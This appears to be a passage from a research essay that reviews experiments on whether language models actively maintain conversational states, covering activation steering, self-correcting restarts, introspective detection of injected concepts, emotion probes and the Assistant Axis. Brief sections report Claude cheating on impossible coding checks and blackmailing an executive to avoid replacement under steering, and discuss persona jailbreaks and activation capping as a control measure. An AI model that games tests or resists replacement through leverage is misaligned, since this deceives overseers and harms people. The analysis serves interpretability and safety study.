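When Claude calls a bliss transcript joyous, it is judging a text. To steer towards bliss, it would have to start from a conversation about something else and write replies that make the state more likely. A model could do either without the other. Williams distinguishes a preference from a value judgement, and both from role-play, in which an actor keeps track of a character's pain without feeling any. A model could call a transcript joyous because it judges joy to be good, or because it recognises that the speakers sound joyful, and neither would lead it to seek the state.

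One objection to the claim that models seek bliss is that they don't choose it when asked. When Tagliabue and Dung asked Opus 4 what it would most like to talk about or work on, the most common themes were understanding, consciousness and creativity. Nothing like gratitude or cosmic unity appeared in the top ten for any wording of the question. The bliss conversations begin with consciousness, so the model's stated interests match only the start of those conversations.

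The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because the model was asked for a topic or a task, and bliss is mostly a mood. A fairer test would show the model a bliss conversation and an unfinished discussion of something like animal cognition, and let it choose which one to continue.

The answers also depended on the wording. With "Please feel free to talk about anything you want", Opus 4's favourite subject was liminal spaces, such as empty places and moments of transition, and consciousness wasn't in the top ten. When Tagliabue and Dung asked what it would *most* like to talk about, consciousness came up 74 times in 100 answers. Using only one of these prompts would give a misleading idea of how settled the preference is.

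Models' reports about their own condition were no more stable. Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when it had to answer in a code block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate an unrelated dialogue between two friends. Repeated runs with the same prompt differed much less, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points in these cases. Consistent answers to one prompt can therefore falsely suggest that the model is reporting a lasting state.

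Training may also determine the answers directly. Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the commercial models they tried refused to take the questionnaire up to 80–100% of the time, which they attribute to training against emotional or introspective claims. They point out that a denial of feelings or a claim to be suffering is poor evidence of what a model feels if the model was trained to give it. The same applies to a model that has learned to describe its conversations warmly.

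Berg and Kaiser used activation steering to impose a negative or positive state on OLMo-2-32B, and gave it one tool that cleared the steering and another that applied it. The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and random steering on about 7%. In one reply, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, but called the clearing tool in the same turn. It applied the positive state to itself in 13.5% of conversations, only slightly more often than the 10% when no steering had been imposed.

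This asymmetry is a good reason not to infer from exits that models seek pleasant states. It is also better evidence of correction than a model's self-reports, although the model may have been responding to the gloomy replies it had written under steering, which were still in its context.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* considers the opposite case, in which an intervention makes a model's words positive. It argues that if all the model's other behaviour remains negative, the natural conclusion is that the model has only stopped expressing its low state. If some behaviours change and others don't, the model may not be in any such state. For the bliss conversations, the relevant behaviours would be whether the model stays, what it gives up to stay, and whether it finds another way back after an interruption.

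Even consistent choices from a menu might not carry over to an open conversation, where nobody lists the options. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that a model's preferences among conversations are weak evidence of how it behaves on tasks. Apart from the replayed ChatGPT conversations, Ensign and colleagues used exchanges with at most two or three user messages, whereas the bliss state takes dozens of turns to develop. An experimenter could test longer conversations by using a menu to identify a topic the model prefers, then having the model talk at length about something else with a partner who never mentions that topic. If the model brings the topic up, returns to it after the partner changes the subject, and returns less often when doing so slows its progress on a task, then its menu choice predicted how it would steer the conversation.

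## Disturbing the model's internal activations

In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, a model could call a tool to clear the steering from its activations. Most steering experiments offer no such tool, so the model can counter the disturbance only through its later computations or what it writes next. Those experiments are closer to an ordinary conversation, where nobody tells the model how it could fix a problem.

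### A push at every token

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to it. In activation steering, the experimenter adds to it too:

*h* → *h* + *bd*

Here *h* is the residual stream at one layer, *d* is a direction (another list of the same length), and *b* sets the strength of the push. A simple way to find a direction for hostility is to average the activations for hostile texts, do the same for neutral texts, and subtract the neutral average from the hostile one.

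A *sparse autoencoder* supplies many directions at once. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a constant *c* plus a few entries from a very long list of directions:

*h* ≈ *c* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …, with most of the *f* values equal to 0.

Each direction is a *feature*, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as cookery terms. Researchers add more of the cookery feature's direction to push the model towards cookery, and subtract the feature's current contribution, *f*<sub>k</sub>*d*<sub>k</sub>, to switch it off.

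Steering on every generated token stays equally strong however much the model writes, unlike an insult or an inserted paragraph, so a return to the subject can't mean that the disturbance has faded. This is the closest equivalent in a language model to a constant push on a control system. The simple passive system described earlier settles away from its usual level under such a push, so a return is more informative here than after a single disturbance. However, the push is constant only in the activations, and the same direction may matter much more when the model is choosing what to discuss than when it is halfway through a word.

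### Restarts in Llama-3.3-70B

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models as the models answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each response, they picked an unrelated feature at random and boosted it on every token. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. They also excluded more abstract features, because these make it harder to recognise when an answer has gone off topic. They tuned the boost for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering.

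A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, for example with "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt separately. McKenzie and colleagues call a restart *endogenous steering resistance* if it improves the answer while the steering continues.

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, which raised its score from 0 to 75 but still included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

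Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, improved theirs in under 1%. None of the 7,892 trials without steering contained a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the autoencoder, because steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a success rate of 3.6%.

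The difference between Llama-3.3-70B and the rest is harder to explain, because that model is the largest of the five but was also trained differently. Tuning the steering strength for each model also hides any unspoken resistance. If one model can withstand twice as much steering as another, the procedure steers it more strongly until its score falls to about 30. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual, unspoken recovery, but they abandoned it because it flagged recovery where a human rater mostly found none.

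The restarts amount to very weak control by Powers's standard. Steering lowered the average score of Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts from about 90 to 26. Even if every successful restart had raised a response from 0 to 100, restarts would have added only 3.8 points to the average. They also occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering reduced the output to repetition.

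### What sets off a restart

The model might restart its answer because it detects the steering or because it reads its own off-topic text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and had the same model continue them as its own answer without steering. It restarted in 7% of cases after 500-character openings and in 11–13.5% after longer ones, but in only 2–3% of comparable runs with steering throughout. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

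So the text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer. The restart isn't simple continuation of the latest text, which would have gone on about body positions. It is compatible with active maintenance, which also has to work from the transcript. But a fixed habit of writing "wait" after an irrelevant passage would produce the same result. The model could have learned that habit from its training data, which must contain many people who stop and correct themselves. The question is also in the transcript, so the model could use it to recognize the passage as irrelevant.

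The steered runs used the same questions as the runs they were compared with but different openings, so the amount of off-topic text could differ. A closer control would use identical openings and turn steering on in only half the runs.

An experiment on Claude models suggests why steering might make restarts rarer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. When he also added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to answer that the word was intended. Adding the direction after the forced answer did not have this effect.

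The model's verdict therefore depended partly on activations from before the answer. Those activations held a trace of the experimenter's intervention that was not in the text. Steering towards body positions may likewise make an answer about them look intended. The steering would then both cause the departure and weaken the signal of it.

Lindsey's result resembles the false-reading test for a control system, because changing an internal record changed whether the model treated the word as a mistake. However, the model was answering a direct question about its intentions and didn't have to restore anything.

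### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted and written a few sentences about probability, those sentences make further sentences about probability more likely. The rest of the recovery might therefore be continuation. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes by comparing three kinds of steered text:

| What came first | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
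| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage as long as the model's corrected text, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the gain from the correction.

McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The model's own corrective words may provide better context than a generic passage, for instance by naming the mistake. Correcting may activate other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the steering itself as information about what to suppress. If better context explains the recovery, the recovery is still continuation. Using the steering as information would be much closer to active maintenance, because the model would be measuring the disturbance.

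There may also be a duller explanation. McKenzie and colleagues call the 447 cases episodes of steering resistance, a term they define as restarts that improved the answer. If they applied that definition here, they compared successful recoveries with an unselected sample of other continuations. In the main experiment, only 51% of restarts succeeded. Suppose the failed ones scored 8.7, like steered text with nothing before it. The average over all restarts would then be

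0.51 × 54.5 + 0.49 × 8.7 = 32.1,

which is hardly better than the 30.4 after a matched passage. The true average for failed restarts could be higher, but selection might account for much of the unexplained half.

A repetition penalty may also have contributed. The software applied one in the main experiment, making tokens that had already appeared less likely. An off-topic attempt already contains many words about body positions, while a clean explanation of probability does not. If the 447 comparisons used the same setting, the penalty would have discouraged a relapse in the model's own episodes more than in the matched ones.

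To check both points, an experimenter could collect every restart, including the failures, and cut each response right after the words that announce the correction. The model would then write several new continuations with the steering on and the repetition penalty off. If these still did better than continuations after a matched passage, recent on-topic text could not be the whole explanation.

### Features that contribute to restarts

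Showing that a model actively maintains a conversational state requires evidence of an internal signal that registers departures from it. McKenzie and colleagues looked for one by pairing Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers with either the matching question or a different one. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs, switched them off, and repeated the steering experiment.

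Restarts fell by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of first attempts barely changed. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts, so the drop isn't a general effect of damaging the model.

The drop shows that these features contribute to restarting, but three quarters of the restarts still happened without them. It is also unclear what the features represent. Only about half were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, and some had labels such as "Formal acknowledgments sections", though automatic labels are often unreliable. In a test on 20 new questions, switching off the features that were more active on mismatched answers reduced restarts, but so did switching off the others. McKenzie and colleagues had not expected this and don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

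The test on new questions was also small. With all 26 features off, successful restarts fell from 12 to 9, with about 239 responses per condition. An 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the original one would have required about 2,600 responses per condition.

Switching such features on while the model is giving a good answer would be more revealing. If the features signal an error, the model should apologise and start again even though nothing is wrong. The experimenter would have to check that the features don't simply produce words of apology in any context.

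Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect than removing the features. The instruction raised the share of responses in which Llama-3.3-70B restarted from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at around half. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may have made phrases such as "wait" more likely without improving the model's ability to detect errors. To check this, we would need to know how often the same instruction makes an unsteered model abandon a good answer.

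Training produced a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write examples containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgment of the mistake, and a new attempt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the corrections, so that it wouldn't also learn to go off topic. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. They got the same result with nine mixtures of training data. This is good evidence that a model can learn the form of a correction without getting better at correcting. But they tried only one small model and never trained it with the steering on.

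### Layers that pull activations back

Models also correct disturbances without a restart and apparently without a goal. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that successive layers funnel disturbed activations back towards regions that normal text produces. They compare this to a dead trout, whose body shape lets it swim upstream in turbulent water with nothing controlling it, and they describe the model's correction as passive too.

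To map these regions, they took a real activation *x* and drew a circle through it, made of activations of the same size:

*γ*(*θ*) = |*x*| (*x̂* cos *θ* + *u* sin *θ*).

Here *x̂* is the direction of *x*, *u* is a direction at right angles to it, and *θ* is the angle around the circle. They passed points on the circle through several layers and measured how fast the output changed with *θ*. Slow change means the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together, which indicates a basin, while fast change indicates a barrier between basins.

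Activations from different real texts usually had a barrier between them, but artificial activations with similar statistics did not. Artificial activations fed into the model gradually came to behave more like real ones as they passed through further layers.

On this account, steering works by moving an activation over a barrier into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the basin for refusals. The model refused to answer, and its later activations stayed in that basin after the steering stopped. This looks like continuation, because the start of the refusal was available as context for the later tokens. They also steered English text towards Chinese, adjusting the strength each time so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. On ordinary web text, the most likely next token was Chinese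 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength.

These basins differ from those of a conversation. The layers act within the computation of a single token, while a mood or a topic lasts for many turns. The correction also brings activations back to regions that produce coherent text, whatever its subject. An explanation of probability in terms of lying down can be coherent, so the correction doesn't have to return the model to the question. Since the layers do the same kind of work on every token, they also don't explain why a model would write several off-topic sentences before turning back.

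Basins might still contribute after a restart. Once the restart has brought the activations into a region for talk about probability, the barriers could help keep them there, which would make recovery more stable without further monitoring.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* also contributes to research on self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate after researchers disable earlier ones. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that models correct small disturbances to their activations, but less well along the direction of a single feature than along a mixture of two. If so, steering with one feature disturbs the model in a direction where this correction is relatively weak.

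Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and removed the preceding text in some experiments, so it is uncertain how well the map describes a large model in the middle of a conversation. Their result is still a reason to use the word "correction" carefully, because a model can bring a disturbed activation back towards normal without representing the conversation's goal. This correction happens inside the model, whereas in activation capping, outside software keeps activations along the "Assistant Axis" close to the model's usual persona.

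### Detecting a push before it reaches the text

In the restart experiments, the off-topic text was enough to show that something had gone wrong. Lindsey tested whether models can detect a disturbance before it affects their words. He told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the direction for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations, and in others he added nothing.

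Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The injected directions also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the reports.

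Lindsey excludes cases where a model works out its state by reading its own output. In one of these, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then wrote "wait, that's odd". Lindsey counts this as a failure, but it looks just like the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues count as successes. The two experiments therefore measure different abilities, and Lindsey's 20% result doesn't show that internal detection causes the restarts in Llama.

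The prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. A conversation about compost gives the model even less prompting to check for a disturbance.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models' reports of injected thoughts are specific to a change in the activations. In one added condition, they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the models could answer that the text had been tampered with, that the activations had, or that neither had, they failed to tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something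 is unusual without detecting what it is.

A model could actively maintain a conversational state without identifying the source of a disturbance, just as a thermostat works whether sunshine or an oven has warmed the room. But a thermostat must register whether the room is too hot or too cold, and a model would likewise need to detect which way its state has shifted, not only that something is unusual.

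*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on separate information. In Gemma-3-27B, it traced detection to features that respond to many different injections and suppress a default answer of "no". Naming the concept relied largely on other mechanisms in later layers. Before post-training, the same model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model first became able to tell the difference after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training therefore gives at least some models an internal response to disturbances, although this response is a way of answering a question about them.

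*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), the newest follow-up, extends the test to six models that also accept images. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3%, so the injection alone doesn't explain the reports. It raised a false alarm in only 3 of 972 trials. None of the other models clearly showed this ability.

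A picture of an unrelated object cut Gemma's success from 35% to 3%. Stronger injections didn't help, because the model increasingly reported the injected concept as something it could see. With the blank image, it did this in 23% of trials at one strength and 51% at twice that strength. Detecting internal disturbances would be most useful in long conversations, but it may be least reliable there if ordinary text interferes with it as the picture did.

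Reliably detecting an injected direction might not help a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected directions. The best model detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Each fine-tuned model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its original version, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

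Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning may also have made them less robust in general. Still, the result clearly shows that a model can detect a disturbance without opposing it. In a control system, the error signal has to drive the output, but these models used it only to answer a question about their own state.

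### From an assigned task to a mood

The recovery in Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case in this literature of a model returning to its subject while the disturbance continues. But the user chose the subject, and the question stayed in the transcript throughout, so a fixed tendency to answer it, together with a tendency to restart after irrelevant text, could produce the whole effect. The calm in the garden conversation is different because nobody asked for it.

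The effect is also rare. At a success rate of 3.8%, 1,000 steered responses would yield about 38 recoveries. Models that reason at length might recover more often, but they often correct themselves without any steering, so the baseline would no longer be free of restarts.

To test whether Llama can recover in another way, the experimenter could block the phrases it usually uses to announce a restart. Llama might then return to the topic of probability by starting a new section or asking the user to repeat the question. If it kept writing about body positions, its recovery would seem to depend on the blocked phrases.

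A test of mood should push it in both directions. Suppose we steer the garden conversation towards hostility, with no instruction about tone, and the model apologises and becomes calm again while the steering continues. Trained politeness could explain this, so we also steer a fresh copy of the conversation towards gushing enthusiasm about compost. A model that keeps the mood near a reference value should tone this down too, whereas a habit of apologising for rudeness would not produce that correction.

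## Reading the state and its target from the activations

A model that tones down both hostility and gushing enthusiasm must represent which way the mood has shifted. A *probe*, a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from a model's activations, might detect that representation. Researchers have built working probes for moods, personas, positions on a map and the details of hotel bookings. Most of these probes read the current state of a conversation, but showing active maintenance also requires evidence of a target state.

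### Four things a probe must find

In the control equation *o* = *G*(*r* − *v*), the output depends on a measured variable, a reference value and the difference between them. To show that a model works like this, researchers would have to find four things in its activations:

1. a representation of the current state, such as how calm the conversation is
2. a representation of the target, such as how calm the model tries to keep it
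3. a signal for the difference between the two, including its direction
4. a causal effect of that signal on corrective output, so that changing the signal and leaving the text alone changes what the model corrects.

The first is the easiest to find, and it fits all three explanations. A model that merely continues a calm conversation has to represent the calm to extend it, and a model with a fixed habit of soothing angry people has to represent their anger because that is what triggers the habit.

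To find the difference between the state and its target in the activations, experimenters have to vary the target. If the target calmness is always 0.8, a calmness of 0.2 always comes with a difference of 0.6, and a calmness of 0.5 with a difference of 0.3, so any probe that reads the state also reads the difference. Experimenters could vary the target with system prompts that ask for either a calm discussion or a heated argument, and pair each prompt with the same calm and heated messages.

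Even then, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, can mislead. If *r* and *v* can be read separately, the probe can subtract one from the other and give the right difference for a model that never compares them. A signal of whether the two match would be better evidence. Let *v* and *r* each be 0 for calm and 1 for heated, and let the probe's score be *av* + *br*. The matching cases score 0 and *a* + *b*, and the mismatched cases score *a* and *b*. Both pairs have the same total, so the probe can't score both mismatches above both matches. A linear probe that detects mismatches must therefore be using something the model has already computed from the two. A large network may compute many such combinations and never use them, so the fourth item is still necessary.

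The features that contribute to restarts in Llama-3.3-70B are a candidate for the third item, but nobody has established what they represent.

### Moods that the model works out afresh

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built probes for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a deployed model. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, without naming it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, and the activations' projection onto it serves as a probe.

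*World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests that decoding a mood with such probes may show little more than that the text contains words associated with that mood. It repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. The procedure still identified the emotion in stories on new topics, even though the stories never named it. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention his arrest and lost job. The original stories were not available, so the result tests the method and not Claude.

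Some of the results on Claude are harder to explain by vocabulary. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although only one digit had changed.

In one test prompt, which closely resembles the insult in the garden conversation, the user complains that the last response was completely unhelpful and a waste of time. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors at the last token before the model's reply, for this prompt and seven others. The "loving" vector rose in every case, whatever the user's mood. Across the emotions, readings at that token correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model therefore has a tone ready before it starts writing, but these readings don't show what it would do if the kind reply failed.

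They also looked for a mood that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

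Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the emotion vectors are local, meaning that they track the emotion that matters for the next few words. The model may look up a character's mood in the earlier text when needed. An apparently lasting mood would then be many fresh readings of the same transcript. This doesn't rule out active maintenance, but it means a probe for a constantly active target may find nothing even if the model has a target.

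The model also has separate vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's. It uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and invented characters. The vectors for the other party seem to include how the speaker might react, and Sofroniew and colleagues raise the possibility of "emotional regulation" circuits. The reaction would count as regulation in the sense of control only if it depended on a target. The same angry user should then draw a different reaction when the system prompt asks for a heated argument.

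A comparison with the base model, the version before training as an assistant, suggests something more like passive attraction. Training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before a reply, and "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging ones, which is consistent with a fixed shift in the model's usual tone. The changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts, so the model may also be responding to the situation to some degree.

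### A signal that rises with failure

The "desperate" vector comes closer to the third and fourth items. In one test, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers, but one of the checks required it to run impossibly fast. The vector became more active as attempts kept failing. It peaked around when Claude considered a trick that would pass the checks without solving the general problem, and fell once the trick had worked. A signal that tracked distance from a goal would rise and fall the same way.

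Across seven impossible coding tasks, steering against the vector lowered the rate of such cheating to about 5%, and steering equally strongly towards it raised the rate to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with a cheating rate of about 65% when steering against it and about 10% when steering towards it. So an internal state influenced whether the model gave up its first method and found another, which is the kind of change that active maintenance requires.

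It is too early to call this a control loop, for three reasons. The rise and fall come from a single transcript. The prompt stated the goal, as in the restart experiments. And desperation may simply make a model less scrupulous, without representing how far it is from passing. The same steering also raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% in a separate test, where the model could use an executive's affair to prevent its own replacement.

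The false-reading test would help here. An experimenter could amplify the vector while the model is solving a task normally and passing every check. If the vector signals failure, the model should abandon its working method and try others. If the vector only lowers the model's standards, the model should keep the method, because it has no reason to cheat.

Steering the model towards desperation also left no clear trace of emotion in the text, although the model cheated more. Most drift studies score the tone of the transcript, and such scores would miss a state like this.

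### The Assistant Axis

A persona should be easier to follow over a whole conversation than a local emotion. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The model also answered the questions as itself. A judge model identified the answers in which the tested model really took on the role.

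They averaged the activations over each set of answers. The Assistant Axis is then a simple difference:

axis = (average when answering as itself) − (average over the roles it fully played).

A reply's projection onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant end, and ghost and bard lie at the other end. The axis roughly matches the main direction along which the roles differ, so it doesn't seem to be an artifact of the subtraction.

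To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near that persona. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed them to describe their own experience.

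Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a reply's position from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53–77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position, though they note that the message depends on the conversation.

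That qualification matters more than it may seem. Imagine a model whose position carries over from turn to turn, with the latest message having no effect at all:

*x*(next) = 0.8*x* + noise.

Suppose also that the user only responds to the model's previous reply, so that the message reveals *x* exactly. The message then explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the next position. The change, −0.2*x* + noise, has a variance 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times that of *x*. The message explains 0.2² = 0.04 of this 0.4, or 10%. Both figures match the published ones. We therefore can't tell from the regression whether the user is moving the model or following it.

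An experimenter could distinguish maintaining a state from continuing it by sending the same message after different histories. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they asked models to play a role in one turn and then asked a harmful question in the next. The farther the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model answered the question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The history therefore affects the response to the same message, but the instruction to play the role was still in the transcript, so continuation would produce this result without any internal record of the persona.

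### What "loosely tethers" means

Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards a region of personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". A tether would pull a model back after it strayed. The experiments show that a model has a usual position and easily leaves it, but they don't separately show that anything pulls it back.

In Lu and colleagues' best example of a return, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position dropped far from the Assistant end. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and over several turns the position rose into the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. Lu and colleagues call this an Assistant attractor. But the user had asked for just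 the kind of help that keeps a model in its usual persona, so the user's messages could explain the recovery, as they could when a hostile user apologises.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models were more likely to describe themselves in terms of supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. Training probably gave the assistant a default place among personas the model had already learned from text, which explains why so many conversations begin there. That place is a target only if the model also corrects departures from it.

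### Capping as a controller added from outside

The same research includes a complete control loop, but the researchers built it themselves. In *activation capping*, software measures the projection of each activation *h* onto the axis *v*, scaled to length 1, and raises it if it is below a floor *τ*:

*h* → *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. With a floor of 5 and a projection of 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2*v* and the projection becomes 5. With a projection of 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

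This line of code contains all four things that a probe must find. The projection is the current state, *τ* is the target, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ* is the difference, and the added vector is the correction. Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the projection of an average answer in the usual persona. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because capping a single layer had little useful effect.

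Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance across four tests of general ability. The researchers also replayed some conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages unchanged. In one, the user believed they were awakening an AI, and Qwen had originally called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the belief.

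These results show that a model's position on the axis affects what it writes, and that the models' own tendencies were too weak to keep that position in range. The models could still have had a weak corrective process, because a weak controller can also benefit from a second one.

Capping could be adapted to test for that process. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling, which could hold a model away from its usual persona. The software would record how much it subtracted at each turn of a conversation with a neutral partner. If the model merely continues the conversation, that amount should fall as the transcript fills with text in the unusual persona. It would stay roughly constant under a fixed pull toward the usual persona, and grow under a controller that accumulates its correction. A controller with constant gain would produce the same result as a fixed pull, so only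 growth would distinguish a controller from a fixed pull.

### A map, a goal and a plan

Researchers have come closest to decoding both a state and a target in a task with an explicit goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with the whole grid in its prompt. A probe took the model's activations from just before it began to reason, along with a square's coordinates, and classified that square as the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor.

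A small neural network did this correctly for about 70% of squares and placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. A linear probe reached an accuracy of at most 39%, and the researchers infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But a linear probe can only add the contributions of the activations and the coordinates, and the answer depends on how the two combine. The low accuracy may therefore reflect the probe's design more than the model's encoding.

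The researchers then worked out the best move on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37% to 88% depending on wall density. Many apparent failures could therefore be sensible moves by a model with an imprecise map, yet they would lower a goal-directedness score based on behaviour alone.

If the model acts on its map, though, the decoded map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Averaged over grid sizes, it did slightly worse, with 82.5% of moves right on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. The researchers attribute the gap to reducing each blurred decoded position to a single square. When they accepted several likely positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, whether or not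 the model acts on its map. Blurring the real grid to the same extent would give a fairer comparison.

They also tried to decode the next ten moves from the same kind of activations. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning worked better, giving the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in only 0.1%, but this baseline is too low because routes often run straight. If each move repeats the last one 70% of the time, guessing one direction for all five moves would succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of cases. The evidence that the activations encode the next move is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they encode a plan.

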